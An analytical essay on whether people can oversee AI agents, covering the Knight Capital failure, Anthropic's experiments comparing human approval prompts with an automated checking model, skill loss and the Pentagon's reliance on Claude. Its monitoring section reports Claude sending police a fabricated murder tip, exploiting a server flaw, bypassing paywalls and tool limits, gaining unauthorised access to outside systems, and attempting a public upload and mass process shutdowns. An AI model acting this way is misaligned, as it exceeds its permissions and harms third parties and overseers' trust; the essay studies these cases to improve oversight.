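Agents that spend money are still at an early stage. On 17 November 2026, Klarna opened a waiting list for an assistant that finds a product and buys it for the user (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Only a small group has access (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*, 2026). Without the assistant, Klarna's customers spent $4.5 billion on its payment card in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier (PYMNTS, *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps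 111%*, 2026). If Klarna withdrew the assistant, they could go back to choosing and paying for things themselves.

Share trading is a guide to what happens when machines act too fast for people to approve each step. Trading programs have operated at high speed for many years, though most have followed fixed rules and are simpler than today's AI agents. Their best-known failure was on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

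The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, explained the causes in an order the following year. A Knight technician had to copy new code to eight servers and missed one. That server still contained an old program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched the old program on. The old program broke a customer's order into many smaller ones. It should have stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the program went on sending orders.

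Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second. Knight could not have had people approve each trade, because at five seconds per approval it would have needed about 7,400 people working without a break.

People had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. Knight had no adequate procedure for such an emergency, so its staff searched for the fault while the system was still trading.

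An automatic limit would have helped much more. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no program enforced it. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. Had trading stopped there, a proportional loss would have been about $140,000.

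A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 already required US brokers to have automatic controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. A broker's staff still use their judgement when they choose the limits, days or months before an order arrives.

Exchanges made a similar change after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Officials had to decide afterwards which trades to cancel, and they chose those more than 60% away from earlier prices. Under a system that began in 2013, shares in most large companies can trade for most of the day only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at one of these limits for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Another rule stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500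 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

These halts do little enough harm to be used on weak evidence, because they are short and apply to all traders at once. But people do not take over trading during the pause, and the same programs start again afterwards. Knight's fallback on the day of its failure was to tell clients to send their orders elsewhere, which mostly meant to other firms' computers. The rules have made individual programs easier to stop, but they have not reduced the market's dependence on automated trading as a class.

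Businesses can apply some of this to AI agents. A firm might cap the refunds that a support agent can give in an hour, or let a security agent patch 1% of its computers and wait to see whether they still work. Such limits only catch problems that affect the number being measured. A sudden jump in refunds is easy to detect, but an agent that gives thousands of customers bad advice may stay within every limit. In cyber defence, even an hour's pause gives attackers more time to exploit the 99% of computers that are still unpatched.

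### Which field is closest to having no human fallback?

Electronic trading already depends on automated programs. Knight's made 1,500 trades a second, which people almost certainly could not do by hand, but these were older programs, so the figure isn't evidence of how reliable AI agents would be in the same role. Among the fields now adopting AI agents, cyber defence is probably the closest to depending on them. Security teams face a growing number of flaws, and their opponents will not slow down if they do. Customer-service firms, by contrast, have shown that they can bring people back, and shoppers can easily do without an agent that buys things for them.

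The claim that cyber defence is coming to rely on agents rests mainly on this reasoning and on what executives and officials said over a few weeks in November 2026. A company could test it directly by switching off its defensive agents and seeing whether its staff could cope, but few would risk that on a live network. A safer test would be a drill on a copy of the network, in which one team attacks with AI and another defends without it.

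## Can people monitor agents once they rely on them?

A firm will stop a faulty agent only if somebody notices the fault. In the R/H model, an operator who has seen nothing wrong has no reason to raise their estimate of the risk, so the agent usually keeps running even when it would be cheap to remove.

People can look for faults before an agent acts, while it works or after it finishes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's default settings originally produced an *approval prompt*, a request that a person allow one action, before each file change or command. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic, which holds the usage records and sells the product.

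### What do experienced users still watch?

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on Claude. It also analyzed Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic could follow from start to finish.

Experienced users of Claude Code run over 40% of their sessions without approval prompts, about twice the share among beginners. But they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

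Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Records from its own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If staff had stopped paying attention, their results would probably have been worse, although better models could have hidden the effect.

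The same figures can also mean that people have given up control over individual steps without adding much other oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. They still let 91% of turns run without interruption. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

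Long turns are difficult to watch. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Some people also run several agents at once. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, said he usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. He still reads each code review that Claude writes for him before it goes to a colleague.

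The data on other companies' agents suggest that people are less involved in complex work. Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds. Mistakes are probably also harder to spot in complex work.

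Anthropic suggests two reasons for the difference. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. It also found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. These questions bring a person back into the work, but only when the model detects that it is unsure, not when it is confidently wrong.

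The study can't show which interpretation is right because it counts the times people stepped in but not the mistakes they missed. Counting missed mistakes requires planting known ones and seeing who catches them, as Anthropic later did for approval prompts.

### How many dangerous commands do people stop?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. Each tester worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

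They stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its *automated check*, a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some of the decline may be because testers who click through prompts quickly also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

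Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Dangerous commands are rare, so a careless click almost always turns out fine. If a programmer sees 100 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one will appear about once every 100 working days, and careful reading will catch nothing dangerous in between.

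Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The planted commands are much better evidence because every tester should have refused them.

The experiment may still understate what people can do. The testers were not working in their own code, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own files were at risk. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The rate for working programmers could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the check.

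Anthropic's results also leave out false alarms, which matter because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Gusto, a payroll company that uses the check, has seen it block something in about 10% of sessions, so it lets most work through. But some of the blocked actions may have been harmless.

### Why did the automated check become the default?

Anthropic released the check as a preview in March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Large companies could still choose whether to turn it on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too.

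Before each action runs, the check assesses whether it is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

Many users had already abandoned the prompts, so for them the check mostly replaced no review at all. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Gusto adopted the check because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to bypass them altogether.

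The company also had a commercial reason to drop approval prompts, because an agent is more valuable if it can work for hours while its user does something else. Among business customers that adopted the check, people who used it completed about 25% more pull requests, though some of that difference may be because busier programmers were more likely to turn it on. Firms that removed human review because it had become a bottleneck had a similar reason to drop the prompts.

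Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the check.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of sessions with human approval and 3% of those with the check. Serious harm would then appear in at least 0.063% of all sessions with human approval and at least 0.072% of those with the check, so the check could look slightly worse. If the systems flagged both equally often, the check would look much better. Users also choose the method themselves, and may choose differently for risky work.

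On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Its published data cover only Claude Code, where users can reverse many mistakes. An agent that does office work may send a customer an email that nobody can take back. Outside testers have since found weaknesses in automated monitoring.

The new default moves Claude Code up the scale of autonomy. When a person had to approve its actions, it was at level 4. Now a second AI model approves them, which puts the person closer to level 5, watching an agent that makes nearly all the decisions. Users used to reach this position gradually as they gained experience, but beginners now start there unless they change the setting.

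Anthropic's staff have also made this change. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the product's developers as saying that "almost every single person" at the company uses the check. If Anthropic or a customer began to distrust it, the obvious fallback would be approval prompts. In the experiment, people using those prompts stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

### What does a person add to the check?

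Using both might seem safest, since a person could review every command the check allows and catch some of what it missed. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
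| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 (13.6%), and a number as low as 6 would come up by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. But that calculation treats every command as a separate trial. If many testers saw the same few commands, a single misleading one could explain much of the gap.

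The overlap probably arises because some dangerous commands look ordinary to both people and AI models. People are therefore less likely to stop the dangerous commands that the check misses. Together, a person and the check would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have stopped 90.5%, which is still a small gain because people stopped so few commands.

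Reviewing every command that the check allows would also be slow. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, the check misses 11% of those, and a person then catches 5% of the ones it missed. Out of a million commands, the check would let through about 110 dangerous ones and the person would stop 5 or 6. At five seconds per prompt, the person would spend roughly 240 hours reviewing for each dangerous command caught.

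Even this may be optimistic, because the experiment tested people and the check separately. Someone who knows that a check has already approved a command may read it less carefully. But a person who sees only a few doubtful commands might do better. Claude Code similarly asks for a person's attention only when something unusual is happening, by returning to approval prompts after repeated blocks. The experiment did not test how well people respond in such cases.

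Layers of review work best when they fail for different reasons. A sandbox, which confines an agent to an isolated part of a computer, therefore complements the check better than a tired reviewer does. It can prevent an agent from deleting a customer database by denying it access, so nobody has to recognise the command as dangerous. Similarly, the trading limits described earlier block an order for its size without anyone judging whether it was sensible. A sandbox takes effort to maintain, because someone has to configure it for each new ability the agent needs.

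A second AI model might share the agent's blind spots, a risk Catalini and colleagues raised about similar models in general. The experiment provides little evidence about this risk because Anthropic planted the dangerous commands. If Claude wrote a dangerous command because it misunderstood a situation, a check built on a similar model might misunderstand the situation too. Measuring this would require a collection of mistakes the agent made on its own.

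### Should people review plans instead?

People appear to pay more attention when they are asked about the work as a whole. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval before it starts work, but only 3% of its requests to approve a single action.

Plans are easier to review than individual actions because there are fewer of them, they are usually in ordinary language, and they concern things the user knows better than the agent, such as what the product is for. A programmer may miss what is wrong with a long shell command but will notice a plan to rewrite a payment system that another team is about to replace. Claude also tends to stop when there is a choice of plan. In Anthropic's autonomy study, it stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), compared with 11% to ask for approval or confirmation before an action.

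However, users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another method or have changed their minds, so the 39% is not comparable to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers caught. Researchers could get a comparable figure by planting a harmful step in otherwise sensible plans. Without that test, the difference suggests where people are willing to think, but doesn't show how many serious mistakes they would catch.

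Plans also leave out what an agent does when something goes wrong. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A person could have approved a reasonable plan for that task without knowing Claude would do this. In another case, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have interrupted AI training on hundreds of chips. The check blocked both actions.

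This suggests that people should review plans and finished results, while automated checks handle the actions in between. That saves human attention for decisions that people can judge, provided they keep the skills to judge them. It also makes a firm dependent on AI to supervise individual actions. In its February study, Anthropic advised against rules that require people to approve every action, arguing that people should instead be able to monitor the work effectively and intervene when necessary. The approval experiment supports the advice against such rules, but people can intervene only if they know there is a problem.

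### How long can a problem go unnoticed?

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips about the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

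Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it when the company told them on 7 October, and called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam filter had kept it from investigators without any intervention by people monitoring the model.

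The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms. A monitor that looked only for broken rules might have missed the murder tip, because recognising the problem required understanding what such a tip is for.

The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, a pattern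 Anthropic calls "persistence". Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

A more serious case took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did). That search missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It came across the missing set while preparing records for METR, so the discovery was partly due to an outside review.

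Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At five minutes per transcript, human review of the 9.2 million would have taken about 380 people a year. Only AI can look for faults at this scale in a reasonable time, so a company that stopped trusting its models would lose its means of searching their records.

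If a firm discovers a fault late, stopping the agent may no longer be worth the cost. In the earlier illustration, the fault would do $5 million of harm and removing the agent would cost $2 million. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over 100 days and then ends. If the firm discovers the fault on the first day, it can prevent nearly all of the $5 million by stopping the agent. If it discovers the fault after 72 days, it can prevent only $1.4 million, so it would keep the agent running even if it were certain of the fault. If the harm continued indefinitely, stopping the agent would still be worthwhile, but the firm would have 72 days of damage to repair.

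Faster automated checks can shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a better use of human attention than asking people for approval thousands of times. But it might not have caught the police tip, because that model was meant to have internet access.

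Before publishing its October report, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a suspension also reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The company planned to keep access off until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic could accept the disruption because it affected only tests and left customers' agents online. A shop whose agent orders stock from suppliers' websites could not cut off that access without stopping its orders or finding people to place them.

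## Do people keep the skills needed to correct agents?

Even after someone notices that an agent has gone wrong, a person still has to correct it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the hardest work and takes away the practice that prepared them for it. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to AI agents too.

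### Why automation makes people worse at taking over

Bainbridge describes a designer who automates as much of an industrial plant as possible. The human operator gets whatever the designer could not automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Taking over requires practised control and a good knowledge of how the plant behaves, and both fade without use. An operator who has spent years only watching may overcorrect, making the process swing back and forth around its target. They may not be able to tell whether the fault or their own clumsiness is causing the swings.

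The operator of an automated plant takes over only when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do so.

A company may not notice this problem for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant are usually those who used to run it by hand. Their successors won't have that experience. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. Similarly, if a coding agent fixes 95 out of 100 bugs, its engineer has to fix the five hardest without having practiced on the other 95.

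Bainbridge herself names most of the conditions in which the argument is weaker. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can do it automatically, so nobody has to take over. Frequent alarms and running the plant by hand for part of each shift both give operators plenty of practice. At one plant she knew of, night-shift operators switched to manual control unless managers were present. She also observes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time.

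Programmers often do have time, because they can undo a bad change and study it later. But shutting down an indispensable agent is by definition very disruptive. So Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to indispensable agents that rarely fail but need urgent correction when they do, as a cyber-defence agent might.

*Deskilling* occurs when experts lose a skill, or beginners never learn it, because a machine does the work. An organisation can also accumulate code or records that nobody there understands, even if its staff are as skilled as ever.

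### Experts who fall out of practice

The most direct evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date.

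The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the tool caused the whole fall, doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would have found one before.

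The days with AI were chosen at random, but the study compares one season with the next, so changes other than the tool may have contributed to the fall. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

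In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as checking that they had seen the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

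A larger Norwegian trial found no deskilling (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
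|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

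Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone, which would be good news for a firm that has to work without its agent for months. But a person who supervises an agent is still using it when they have to correct it, so they are more like the Polish doctors.

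The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection over three years and more than 4,700 procedures. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI tool. In October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

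Experts in other fields have sometimes improved after using AI. Autor and colleagues gave a random subset of 133 US patent lawyers access to AI for three months, then tested everyone without it. According to the newsletter The Signal, the lawyers who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, so their average member outscored about 63% of the comparison group. Among senior lawyers, the difference was 0.45 standard deviations. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, specifies that outside raters would mark the work blind, which is more convincing than relying on the lawyers' own opinions.

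*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a similar finding from a call centre. When the AI assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they got it.

These studies give little reason to think experts permanently lose their skills within months. They are weaker evidence about agents, because the doctors still held the camera and the lawyers still drafted documents. An engineer whose agent writes all the code gets much less practice than they did.

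### Beginners who never learn

The evidence about beginners is more worrying. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic that tested how well developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with and without AI help. According to Anthropic's summary, the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant during this task, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

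Engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill an overseer needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. Engineers without AI made more errors with Trio, and Anthropic thinks that fixing those errors themselves taught them to debug.

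The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the AI, and found six patterns.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
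| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to start with. The results therefore don't establish that beginners can use AI safely if they ask for explanations.

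The newsletter Engineer's Codex objects that the trial measured what people absorbed from a 35-minute tutorial, and that the quiz had no questions on writing code, where AI helps most. The first objection is fair, since nobody knows whether the gap in quiz scores would last for months. The second matters less for oversight, because correcting an agent mainly requires reading code and finding errors. Anthropic, which ran the trial, sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

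An experiment in high-school mathematics gives better evidence that the tool's design matters, because the researchers decided which students used which tool. Yao reports that students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got grades 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in exams without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades did not suffer.

Yao's own study follows 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, between 2018 and 2025. Yao infers AI use from how they practised, such as how often they solved a problem on the first attempt. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use (by one standard deviation) were associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. The association was smaller and not statistically significant among those who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Yao's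 explanation is that the contests' qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise and exclude those who let it do the practice for them. The measure is rough, because solving problems on the first attempt can also be a sign of talent.

Junior patent lawyers showed a similar split. They gained nothing on average in the test without AI, but more of them did very well or badly than in the comparison group. A firm therefore cannot assume that a junior who produces good work with an agent could also correct the agent's mistakes.

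### Fewer people starting out

Beginners also have to get a job before they can learn from it. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to compare jobs in which AI can do much of the work with jobs in which it can do less. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

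AI may be responsible for only part of this. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps. The unemployment rate for new graduates as a whole reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

For future oversight, the cause matters less than the number of people in training. If 19% fewer people enter a profession and a quarter of entrants (an invented figure) never learn to debug properly, it will have about 61 capable debuggers for every 100 it would otherwise have had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment had grown among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. Firms seem to want such knowledge while giving fewer young people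 the chance to acquire it, which is the "Missing Junior Loop" that Catalini and colleagues warned about.

### Code that nobody understands

A skilled engineer can still struggle to correct a program that nobody in the company has read. The most specific figures come from a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies, reported in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The leaders said 35% of AI-generated code went into use before their teams fully understood it, and 81% of them said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

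Undo, the company behind the survey, sells debugging software, so it benefits if managers worry about bugs. The survey's figures are also managers' impressions of other people's work. An incident "linked to" AI tools may have had several causes, and large companies had outages before they used agents.

Undo's survey may be a poor guide to whether debugging has become slower. Engineers reportedly spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, but there is no comparable figure from before they used AI. If an engineer used to spend 20 hours writing code and 17 debugging it, and an agent halved the writing time, the new figures would be almost the same as Undo's, although no bug had become harder to fix. It is more telling that 79% of the leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, which fits the human bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues found.

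Unfamiliar code probably still takes longer to repair. Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, points out that an engineer who maintains code an agent wrote in seconds may never know it as well as a human author would have. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent would follow its plan. Both habits save time, but they leave developers knowing little about the code when it fails.

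Companies had this problem long before AI. Old business software is full of undocumented assumptions that only a few long-serving engineers know about. An agent can help by explaining a program whose authors left years ago, or by keeping better notes than they did. But a team that needs an agent to explain its code also needs one to correct it. In Undo's survey, 93% of leaders said an AI hallucination (a confident but false output) had led someone to misdiagnose the cause of a problem. A team that understands its code is more likely to notice when an agent's diagnosis is wrong.

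### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim than Bainbridge, that "oversight degrades the overseer." Someone who spends the day reviewing an agent's work does less of the thinking that good review requires. They get tired, rely on shortcuts and approve more readily. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

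The claim combines tiredness with loss of skill, and the evidence for tiredness is stronger. Testers in Anthropic's approval experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for much more than half an hour. A tired reviewer can recover with a break, but someone who has lost a skill has to relearn it. Mitchell and colleagues review other people's research and report no experiment. They describe the training loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

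They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and requires the person to keep track of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. This is plausible but hard to test, and faster improvement could also mean fewer mistakes to catch.

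Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which is some evidence against the claim that oversight simply wears people down. The figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments, and people who found supervising an agent tedious may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index combines a survey of about 9,700 Claude users with records of how they used it. In the survey, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable, and 68% said they learned more with it. People who delegated more whole tasks to Claude were more likely than others to say their skills had gained value, and about as likely to say they were learning more.

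Anthropic acknowledges that these answers do not rule out skill erosion. A skill can become more valuable because fewer people have it, so an engineer whose debugging is getting worse might still earn more for it. The sample also leaves out infrequent users, who may include people who felt that Claude was harming their abilities. Anthropic ran the survey and sells the product, though its own trial of developers suggests the opposite of what these answers do.

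People may also misjudge their skills because they mostly see their results with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first alone, then with AI available, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This gap may exist because weaker solvers asked for help more often. But people consistently did better with AI than they did afterwards without it, so someone who judged their ability by their recent work with AI would probably overestimate it.

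Tests without AI are therefore better evidence than surveys, even though they are much smaller. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while experiments that measure learning have had about a thousand participants at most. The tests so far suggest that beginners who hand their work over to AI learn less from it, but the results are mixed on whether experts lose any skill. None of the tests followed people who had spent years supervising agents and then had to do the work themselves.

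## What has happened when AI systems were taken away?

The experiments on skill took AI away from individuals, usually for a single test. An organisation that loses an AI system also has to find a replacement, reorganise the work it had built around the old one and decide which tasks can wait. The US Department of Defense had to do all this in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude models from its networks. Reporters have followed that removal closely, so it is the best case to start with.

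### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to contracts of $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By February 2026, Claude was still the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on its classified networks. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* attributes this partly to Claude being the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud service, which makes up the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud computing. The military seems to have ended up with a single supplier mostly because Claude was easy to install.

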